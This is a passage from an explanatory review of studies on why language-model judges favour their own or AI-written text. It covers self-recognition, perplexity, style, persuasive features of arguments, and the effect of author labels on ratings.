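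GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy in the pairwise test, while the other two models were close to chance overall. All three were most accurate when the other summary was written by a human. In the individual test, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to recognise its own summaries, and it rarely labelled a summary as its own, even when it had written it.

To see whether recognition affects preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further (*fine-tuning*) to recognise their own summaries. As controls, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer of two summaries. The table shows some results for GPT-3.5, which was trained on some CNN/DailyMail articles and tested on others. Each figure is the average probability that it gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no leaning either way.

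| Extra training | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Spot its own summary | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |

Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. This supports the causal claim because the recognition training taught the model only who wrote each summary, not which was better. The control models fell on the same line. If any extra training made a model favour itself, they would have shown more self-preference without more self-recognition. The training also did not improve the summaries, since judges on average slightly preferred those by the original models.

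But the controls also suggest another explanation. A model trained to pick the longer summary gave almost the same answers to both questions, presumably because it picked the longer summary whatever it was asked. The training and test prompts all showed two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2", so fine-tuning may have taught the model one rule that it applied to every question. If so, a model trained to pick its own summary would also pick it when asked which it preferred, and the recognition and preference scores would fall on a straight line even if recognition had no effect on preference in an ordinary judge.

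Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully establish that self-recognition causes the preference. They note that their fine-tuning concerns a model's general ability to recognise its own writing, and doesn't show that recognising a *particular* text makes the model favour that text. To test for that effect, they suggest disguising individual texts.

### Disguising the author

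Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, ran this test with five judges. The judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each answer included the chosen option and the reasoning behind it. The study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. In these cases, judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

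The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges recognised their own answers less often and became less likely to prefer them. A drop in quality doesn't seem to be the reason, because people rated the original and altered versions as equally good, and the same changes had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer. This is better evidence than the fine-tuning that recognition causes the preference, since nobody had retrained the judges. However, swapping words also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so familiar wording could still be the cause.

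In the next test, the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in its own style. Recognition and self-preference both increased, even though removing the difference in style was expected to make the judge's own answer harder to recognise.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges were now choosing the answer they agreed with. If a judge interprets a character in the story as lying, it will prefer the answer with that interpretation and also guess that it wrote that answer. Agreement can therefore produce a correlation between recognition and preference without either causing the other.

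Agreement doesn't fully explain the preference, though. In another test, the researchers paired the rival's correct option with reasoning written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with reasoning by the rival. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two smaller ones became less likely to. The larger judges' shift suggests that they favoured their own prose even when it contradicted their original answer.

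In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the judges' apparent self-preference disappeared after controls, but they were evaluating selections that they or other models had made, not prose. A list of selections offers few clues to its author, so we would expect this result if self-preference depends on judges recognising their own work. We would also expect it if judges simply like their own style.

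### Models that fail to recognise themselves

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten models could recognise their own answers. The models wrote "security questions" whose answers were meant to reveal whether a model was talking to itself. One question asked for an invented entity with three unique powers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

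The researchers found no consistent self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. In general, strong models picked their own answers, and weak models picked the strong models' answers. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked the models which answer they *preferred*.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that models asked to pick out their own writing choose the text they rate best. Developers train models to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly, so a model may identify any highly rated answer as its own. In that case, the preference would cause the apparent self-recognition, rather than the other way round.

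Some of the successes also depended on obvious clues. Claude 3 Opus identified its own answers of up to 100 words 82% of the time when they began with a preamble, such as a polite comment on the request, and 62% of the time when they had neither a preamble nor a refusal.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. When the models had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten, they were right 10–11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Some models' explanations often linked good writing with these families.

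The models also had to classify each text, shown alone, as their own or not. Their average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, both below the 90% that a model would score by always answering "no".

Accuracy is a harsh measure here, however. Imagine a model that claims 60 of its own 100 texts and 135 of the other 900. It is four times as likely to claim a text that it wrote, but its accuracy is:

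(60 + 765) / 1,000 = 82.5%

The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is a fairer measure because it counts both missed texts and false claims. The imaginary model would score 0.41, and a model that claimed every text as its own would score 0.18. All ten real models scored below 0.30, so the evidence for self-recognition in this experiment is weak even by this measure.

Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference. But a model's answer to "did you write this?" also depends on how readily it claims authorship. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning gave uncertainty as the reason to answer no. Bai and colleagues also point out that some developers may have trained their models not to claim authorship.

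### Do the results conflict?

The studies of self-recognition conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared models' own texts with different alternatives. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024), for example, this small Llama model could at first tell its own texts from both people's and other models' on most of the datasets, partly by their length. After all the texts were trimmed to the same length, it could still tell its own from people's, but it lost most of its ability to tell them from other models'.

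| Test | Other authors | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | People and two models | Pick own text from two | GPT-4 73.5% accurate, others near chance |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | People and several models | Pick own text from two | Above chance against people, weak against models |
| Davidson and colleagues | Nine models | Pick own text from two, three or five | No consistent recognition |
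| Bai and colleagues | Nine models | Claim a text or name its author | Near chance at naming authors |

The last two tests included no human writing, which is the easiest kind for a model to tell from its own. A model that picks out its own text when the alternative is human may only be recognising AI writing. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has this problem too. Its self-recognition test pairs a model's continuation of a text with the human original, so a model could pass without being able to tell its own writing from another model's.

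The evidence on whether GPT-4 recognises its own writing is mixed. It could distinguish its summaries from other models', but GPT-4 Turbo picked its own short answers to security questions only 52% of the time when the answers contained no preamble or refusal. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the short, structured summaries or a difference in model versions may explain the difference in results.

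### Looking inside the model

A model may also process its own writing differently without being able to say that it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. The researchers measured *entropy*, which is low when a model is confident about what comes next. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's.

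The effect was almost absent in the smallest models tested and grew with size. In Llama 3.1 70B, it was largest when the text appeared as the assistant's reply, but it remained when the text appeared in a user's message, which is where a judge usually reads the texts it compares. The models could also report when someone else had written words attributed to them, but this explicit ability used a different internal mechanism. A model that fails the test by Bai and colleagues may therefore still respond to its own writing. This doesn't show that the model *favours* that writing, because it can be confident about the next word without judging the text to be good. Part of the effect also comes from how unsurprising the text is, which is similar to the explanation based on familiar wording.

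Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a signal of authorship itself in Llama's internal activity. They recorded this activity as the model read its own texts and texts by people, using cases where it had identified the author correctly. From the average difference in activity between the two kinds of text, they obtained a direction that they could strengthen or weaken in the model.

At the right strength, adding this direction made the model claim to have written every text in a test set, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Adding it only while the model read a text also changed its judgment. Adding it had little effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it doesn't simply make the model say yes. The original, untuned version of the model could not recognise its own text, which suggests the ability comes from the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

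These experiments controlled what the model said about authorship but did not test whether this changed its rating of the text. The next step is to use the same method to make a judge treat a text as its own and see whether its score goes up. If the score stayed the same, that would be evidence against the claim that self-recognition causes the preference, at least for that model.

### Recognition when grading code

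Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared recognition with two other possible causes, length and perplexity. Their judges checked outputs against lists of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. For the coding and instruction-following tasks, a computer could establish the right answer. For the medical conversations, they treated the majority vote of five models as the right answer.

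Their measure uses the criteria that an output fails. It divides how often a judge wrongly passes its own outputs by how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge wrongly passed 20% of other models' failures, a ratio of 1.88 would mean it wrongly passed about 38% of its own.

Nine judges also classified each output as their own or not. The table shows the ratio for their own outputs that they recognised and for those that they did not.

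| Task | Recognised as its own | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Following instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On coding, judges were much too generous to outputs they recognised as their own. When they didn't recognise their own outputs, they judged them more strictly than other models' outputs. On instruction following, the difference was small and the confidence intervals overlapped. In medical conversations, judges barely favoured even the outputs they recognised.

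The coding ratio also varied with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. These figures come from 12 judges, including GPT-5, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. Perplexity explained less of the preference. Among the outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the coding ratio was still 1.48, so judges favoured their own code even over other code they found about equally predictable. The higher-perplexity groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to support firm conclusions.

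The coding result fits the claim that recognition causes the preference, but the researchers observed recognition rather than manipulating it. A judge that thinks a program is correct may, for that reason, both pass it and claim to have written it. One check would be to look at programs by other models that the judge wrongly claims as its own. If the judge is too lenient on those as well, then its belief about authorship, or the good opinion behind that belief, matters more than true authorship. Pombal and colleagues split only the judges' own outputs by recognition, so their figures can't show whether this happens.

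GPT-5's results don't fit easily with the idea that judges favour work they knowingly recognise as their own. It wrongly marked as passed 38% of the coding tests that its own programs had failed, against an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models. This ratio of about 20 was the highest in the study. Yet in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 almost never said that it had written its own texts. Recognition may differ between code and prose, and GPT-5 may recognise its code without saying so. It may also miss the same bugs when grading that it missed when writing, a problem that corrections for quality try to address.

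### Recognising AI text as such

Recognition could explain a general preference for AI writing only if models also recognised text by other models. Current models do badly when asked directly whether a text is AI-written. In pilot work for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. The AI messages came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI with any of the five prompts tested, and Claude labelled at most 14% of its own.

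The AI messages were hard to identify because the models had written them to sound like casual group chat, often imitating a particular student, and had revised some after students pointed out what still sounded artificial. The models' confidence ratings were also more informative than their answers. For a randomly chosen pair of one AI and one human message, Claude's ratings ranked the AI message as more likely to be AI 69–90% of the time, depending on the prompt, and GPT-5.4's did so 53–73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Claude could therefore tell the messages apart to some extent, but it required too much confidence before answering "AI".

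In Laubrock's main experiments, which used six open models, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could separate human from AI texts well. The models themselves could not do this in their answers, and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI. On average, the training that turns a model into a chatbot made the answers worse.

So models may have an internal signal of AI authorship that their answers about who wrote a text don't reflect. The signal might still affect which product they choose or how highly they score an essay, but Laubrock didn't test such choices or scores. To test whether it causes the general preference, an experiment would have to measure the signal and the model's choice on the same pairs of texts, then change the signal without changing the words. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't distinguish a model that responds to AI authorship from one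 that favours features common in AI prose.

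## Which features of a text sway a model?

A model could favour AI-written text without recognising it as AI-written, if that text has more of the features that sway models. Researchers have tested whether models are swayed by familiar wording, style, the arguments in a text and how closely it keeps to the question.

### Familiar wording

A language model reads a text token by token and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity sums up how unexpected the whole text was:

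perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | earlier tokens) )

*T* is the number of tokens, and *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave token *i* based on the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 20, so one unlikely token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, because two models may give the same sentence different probabilities.

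Models write by picking likely tokens, so their own text is usually predictable to them. Judges may therefore favor their own text because they favor predictable text in general. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. They measured how much more predictable one answer was to the judge than the other, grouped the pairs by this difference, and compared the judge's choices with the human votes. Four of the six judges leaned toward the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The exceptions were Dolly and StableLM, two weak early models.

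The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers. If that holds generally, self-preference is a special case of a preference for familiar text.

Familiarity might also help explain why models from different companies favor the same AI-written text, since one model's prose may be predictable to another with similar training. In a follow-up consistent with this idea, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models judged only other models' answers and also favored the low-perplexity answer more than people did.

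All of this evidence is correlational, and every answer came from a model, so the study can't show that familiarity makes models prefer AI writing to human writing. A more direct test would use pairs like those in Laurito and colleagues' study, but only ones where the model found the human and AI descriptions equally predictable, and check whether it still preferred the AI version.

The study also couldn't test its hypothesis on the judge that seemed to need it most. GPT-4 had the highest self-preference score of eight models, but Wataoka and colleagues had no way to obtain its perplexities. When human voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed 42.5% of the time. The score is the difference between the two:

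0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520

This probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and when one side is usually better, many of the votes against it are mistakes. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and that the voter and an unbiased judge each get a random 10% of pairs wrong. The judge would agree with 89% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 50% of the votes against it, so it would score 0.39 even with no self-preference.

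In most of the examples the researchers looked at, the two answers differed in style. When asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. The human voter chose GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 chose its own.

### What perplexity leaves unexplained

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether familiarity alone explains which answers model judges prefer. If it does, judges should be equally likely to pick either of two equally predictable answers. The study compared languages, since models are trained on far more English than Yoruba, for example. It showed judges a right and a wrong answer to a factual question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges still favoured English answers when the question was in English.

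A correct answer can have high perplexity just because the judge model would have phrased it differently. To control for this, the researchers had each judge answer the question in its own words, had GPT-4.1 insert the candidate answer into that reply, and calculated perplexity over only the inserted words.

For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity between two answers was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation in the judge's preferences. The judge was also more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one at the same difference in perplexity.

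Adding language as a variable in the statistical model improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. But some judges scored close to chance in Yoruba and Swahili even when both answers were in the same language, so part of what looks like bias may be poor comprehension. Zhou and colleagues also warn that leftover differences in phrasing add noise to their perplexity figures, which would make perplexity look less important than it is.

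Two other results support this. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were still lenient toward their own faulty code among the outputs they found most predictable. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* points out that familiarity can't explain why scores shift when only a text's stated author changes.

### Putting both answers in the same style

A more direct way to test a feature is to remove it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. They then checked whether each model still favoured its own answer.

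Each judge model compared its own answers with another model's on 500 everyday requests, in both orders. To separate bias from answer quality, the researchers took the rate at which the judge picked its own answers and subtracted the rate at which a panel of other models picked them. If a judge picks its own answers 60% of the time and the panel picks them 55% of the time, the bias is 5 points. In a check, the panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

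| Judge | Style | Bias before (points) | Bias after (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no chat training | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no chat training | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |

Sharing a style therefore cut the bias by 30% to 61%. The percentages for the two large models mean little because those models had little bias to begin with. With 500 requests, the drop from 2.0 to 1.2 points amounts to four answers. The result for the small Llama model is much more reliable because the drop amounts to more than 50 answers.

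The experiment can't separate style from familiarity, because rewriting an answer also replaces the wording that was predictable to the judge. Some bias remained after the rewriting, which Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest may be due to the answers' content. That would fit Mahbub and Feng's conclusion that judges choose the answer they agree with when both are in the same style.

Training also affects how much a model favors its own answers. When the researchers trained a small Llama and a small Qwen model on the same conversations, their biases were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately. Models trained on the same data may write and judge more alike, and so favor their own answers less. But this doesn't necessarily make them fairer to human writers. If two models come to favor the same kind of AI prose, their self-preference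 falls while their shared preference stays the same or grows, and a panel of other models might not reveal it.

### What persuades models and people on ChangeMyView

The studies discussed so far compare texts written by models. Chen, Chen and Li examined which features of *human* arguments sway models, using the 3,016 pairs of *ChangeMyView* replies described earlier. On those pairs, eight models playing the poster agreed only slightly with the real posters.

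Their measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so a model that guessed at random would match the posters 50% of the time, however often it said yes. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched them 58.9% of the time:

(0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

The models agreed more with one another, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548. Even the lowest of these was slightly higher than any model's kappa with the posters.

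This suggests that models share a way of judging arguments, but it doesn't show that they judge differently from people in general. Each human verdict comes from one poster, whose background and mood the models couldn't know. Other people might not have agreed with the posters much either, but the study didn't test this. Some of the replies counted as failures may have changed the poster's mind later in the conversation.

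The researchers then calculated odds ratios relating each feature of a reply to its success with posters and with models. A ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature succeeded more often, and a ratio below 1 means less often.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| New words, not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
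| Bullet points, numbered lists and similar formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

People and models disagree most clearly over new content. Replies that used vocabulary from outside the original post did better with people and worse with models. Both effects are modest. The odds ratio of 1.15 for people would raise a reply's chance of success from 50% to about 53%, and the ratio of 0.91 for models would lower it to about 48%. The measure also counts only words, so it can miss a new point made in the poster's own vocabulary or mistake an old point in different words for a new one.

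The study gives no good reason to think that formatting such as bullet points sways models more than people. The effect of formatting was statistically significant for models (*q* = 0.019) and just missed significance for people (*q* = 0.050), but the estimated effect is slightly larger for people. The model analysis pooled eight models' judgments of every reply, which made a small effect easier to detect.

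GPT-5.1 also labelled each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded posters 41.7% of the time and models 24.3% of the time, but there were only about 60 of them (1% of replies). Replies that made all three appeals were much more common, and persuaded models more often (65.9%) than posters (57.1%).

How these features sway a model depends partly on its task. When the models predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to convince, and their responses to most of the features moved closer to the human pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of all its judgments as the poster, but in only 8.6% as an observer. The same model may therefore respond to different features when it defends a view than when it assesses someone else's argument.

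### Do AI-written arguments have these features?

People wrote every reply in the *ChangeMyView* data before today's chatbots existed. So the odds ratios can help explain a preference for AI arguments only if AI arguments have more of the features that sway models.

AI-written arguments probably do sway models more in one respect, because a model that writes in response to a question tends to stay close to its wording. The passages that Tan and colleagues had models write shared about twice as much wording with the question as Wikipedia passages did. A model that penalises new vocabulary should favour the model-written passages.

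AI arguments also resemble each other. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 debates in *The New York Times* with essays by five models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In one debate, on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued the same thing. The others made different points, for example that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification is really a search for the sacred.

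The 3.4% figure somewhat overstates the contrast. Each model wrote several essays per debate, and the researchers compared only its most typical argument, whereas they counted every human writer's argument. When they asked each model for a varied set of essays, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of its main arguments were unique within the set. Even so, a typical model came up with only about half of the different arguments that people made.

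The AI essays resembled one another in their supporting points as well as their main arguments. Among essays that defended the same position, 9.1% of the models' supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% of the human writers'. People gave more specific cases and remedies, such as requiring companies to use complex passwords and patch their software, while the models relied more on abstractions, such as the costs that a company's security failures impose on everyone else. The models also hedged more, taking a strong stance in 63.4% of their essays on yes-or-no questions, compared with 76.1% for people.

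Hedging might weaken an argument less with a model than with a person, since definite words helped persuade *ChangeMyView* posters but made no clear difference to models. This inference combines two separate studies, and strength of stance isn't the same as a count of words like "certainly".

Other traits of AI arguments should make them less persuasive. *I understand your perspective* compared human replies that had changed a poster's mind with replies by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to posts on the same forum. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with the phrase in the title. They also offered emotional or practical support far more often than the human replies, but were less likely to share knowledge or point to common ground, the two cues most closely linked to changing a poster's mind. If models discount emotional appeals, as the *ChangeMyView*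 results suggest, the extra warmth is unlikely to make AI arguments more persuasive to them. The three models tested are old, however, and newer ones may write quite differently.

### Do models favour the argument they would have made?

These findings suggest that a model may favour an argument because it would have made the same argument itself, though no one seems to have tested this directly. Such an effect would go beyond a preference for familiar wording, because a person could make the model's argument in very different words and still benefit.

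The closest evidence comes from Kim, Chang and colleagues, who tested six automatic evaluators. Three were judges and three were *reward models*, which developers train to predict which texts people will prefer. In each comparison, one essay's main argument was unique, and the other essay made a main argument that other writers had also made. Among the human essays alone, where AI authorship can't explain a preference, the evaluators favoured the common argument in 59–75% of debates, and the preference was statistically significant for five of the six.

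However, common arguments may be common because they are good. They also tend to answer the question directly. An essay on purification rituals might lose because a judge thinks it is off topic, regardless of what the judge would have argued.

The evaluators also compared human and AI essays that made the *same* main argument. Five of the six favoured the AI essay in 89–100% of debates. The sixth, a reward model trained on preferences in creative writing, was evenly split. So differences in the main argument don't explain most of the preference for AI essays, and the supporting points, structure and prose must matter a great deal. No people compared these essays, so the AI versions may also have been better by human standards.

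An experiment could separate these explanations. The reader model would first write its own arguments on a topic. It would then read human-written arguments that people had rated as equally strong and relevant, only some of which matched its own. If it favoured the matching ones, neither AI prose nor general quality could be the reason.

### When relevance matters more than style

Most of the evidence that familiarity and style sway models comes from models asked to score or compare texts. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, instead measured how texts affected models' answers, and found that style made little difference.

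They collected web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a reader model two passages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer using only those passages. A passage's *win rate* was how often the model gave the answer that passage supported, measured against many opposing passages and with each pair shown in both orders. The reader models included GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2.

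For most of the models, the best predictor of a passage's win rate was its similarity to the question. The exception was GPT-4, for which the link was weak. Readability and variety of vocabulary didn't matter. Perplexity had at most a small effect, but Wan and colleagues measured it with GPT-2, which makes it a poor test of the familiarity hypothesis. A passage that is predictable to GPT-2 may be less predictable to GPT-4.

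The researchers then edited the passages. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should barely change a passage's style or relevance. Compared with this control, adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the passage to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when they changed very little, such as adding a sentence at the top that identified the question the text was about.

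This fits the earlier experiments with conflicting passages, in which AI wording raised a passage's quality ratings but hardly affected answers. Relevance affected answers more, and a passage written for the question often had a large advantage.

Wan and colleagues also found that models' ratings of how convincing a passage was, on a scale from 1 to 5, had little connection with how often the passage won.

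Wan and colleagues' finding about references may not hold for newer models. In the *ChangeMyView* study, which included models as recent as GPT-5.5, replies with links were more persuasive to models, and so were replies that combined an appeal to credibility with other appeals. But people who include links may also write better replies in other ways, a problem Wan and colleagues avoided by changing the references directly. The tasks also differed, since the *ChangeMyView* models had an opinion to defend.

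Repetition can also sway a model, though it has little to do with the quality of the evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models documents on both sides of a question and then added more. Repeating the same evidence still affected the models' answers, although less than when they had started with only their own prior belief. Repetition could matter more as models write more of the web. If five models asked about cleanliness all produce the same argument, another model searching for evidence may find that argument five times and a distinctive human one only once. The AI-written side would then have an advantage even if the searching model were indifferent to style.

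## Does it matter who the model is told wrote the text?

Readers often know, or think they know, who wrote a text. An author's name may appear at the top, a prompt may mention the source, or a file may be called "Document_from_Claude". EU law now also requires machine-readable marks on AI output (Popov, 2026, *Same Text, Different Filename*), so models may see source labels more often.

### Good answers under an unpopular label

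In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the text and the label separately. They used 150 health questions, each with one answer by a human professional and one by GPT-4o in a similar length and format. Forty people rated some of the answers for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Each answer was labelled "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", and the label could be true or false.

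| Answer written by | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The human label was worth 0.11 to 0.14 points, while GPT-4o's authorship was worth 0.22 to 0.25. The two effects work against each other when the labels are true and add up when they are false:

True labels: 3.78 − 3.67 = 0.11 in favour of GPT-4o

False labels: 3.92 − 3.56 = 0.36 in favour of GPT-4o

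An experimenter who used only true labels would therefore see less than half of the advantage that GPT-4o's text has by itself.

Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed the same two preferences as people. All eight rated answers higher when they were labelled human, and in most cases the difference was significant. They also all rated GPT-4o's answers significantly higher than the professionals', averaged across labels.

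Sun and colleagues also looked inside several open models. The models' ratings were less certain under the AI label than under the human one. A meaningless placeholder in the same position did not have this effect, so the label's meaning must matter. The models also gave more attention to a human label than to an AI label, which the researchers interpret as a sign of reliance on the human label. But the placeholder received the most attention, so attention to a label is a poor measure of how much a model relies on it.

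### How much is a human label worth?

The largest effect comes from a study of literary writing, *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026). It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial story about a bus ride in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of these styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose whether Queneau's version (in English translation) or GPT-4's better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

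| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Shift from true to swapped | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The models shifted toward text labelled as human-written 2.5 times as much as people did, and each of the 13 models shifted more than people did.

The original labels weren't matched, since one named a famous author and the other called GPT-4's text "generated". So Haverals and Martin retested the models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and then with "a human" and "an award-winning AI". Both times, the shift was about as large as with the original labels. They didn't retest people, so the comparison between people and models is based only on the original labels. A further experiment replaced GPT-4 with 14 different AI writers and found a shift of 25.8 points among 14 model judges, so the effect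 isn't specific to GPT-4's prose.

Labels even changed how strictly models applied a rule. In an exercise that bans the letter *e*, the human version obeys the ban and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with true labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped labels. People chose it less often when the labels were swapped, down from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33, though these numbers are small.

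The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version when the labels were true, but dismissed the same words as excessive when the labels were swapped. The models gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may be justifications rather than causes of the choices.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that labels affected people more than language models. In the study, 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either no labels or the same label on every comment.

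| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

People rated sound comments about the same under every label, but they were much more forgiving of bad reasoning when they believed a person had written it.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments. The author labels had a small overall effect on the ratings, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. The ratings depended much more on which model gave them.

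*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found an even smaller effect. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics, then rated how far they agreed with each one. The prompt attributed the statement to "a person", to an AI or to a more specific source, or gave no source. Compared with no source, an AI label lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. All three also agreed slightly less when the source was "a person". But OpenAI's o3-mini agreed 0.60 points more with statements attributed to an AI and 0.67 points more with those attributed to a person.

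More specific labels had much larger effects. When the text was attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by about 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the label was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle. DeepSeek's ratings seem to have depended on whether the opinion suited the author as well as whether it was right.

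### "Your own" or "another model's"

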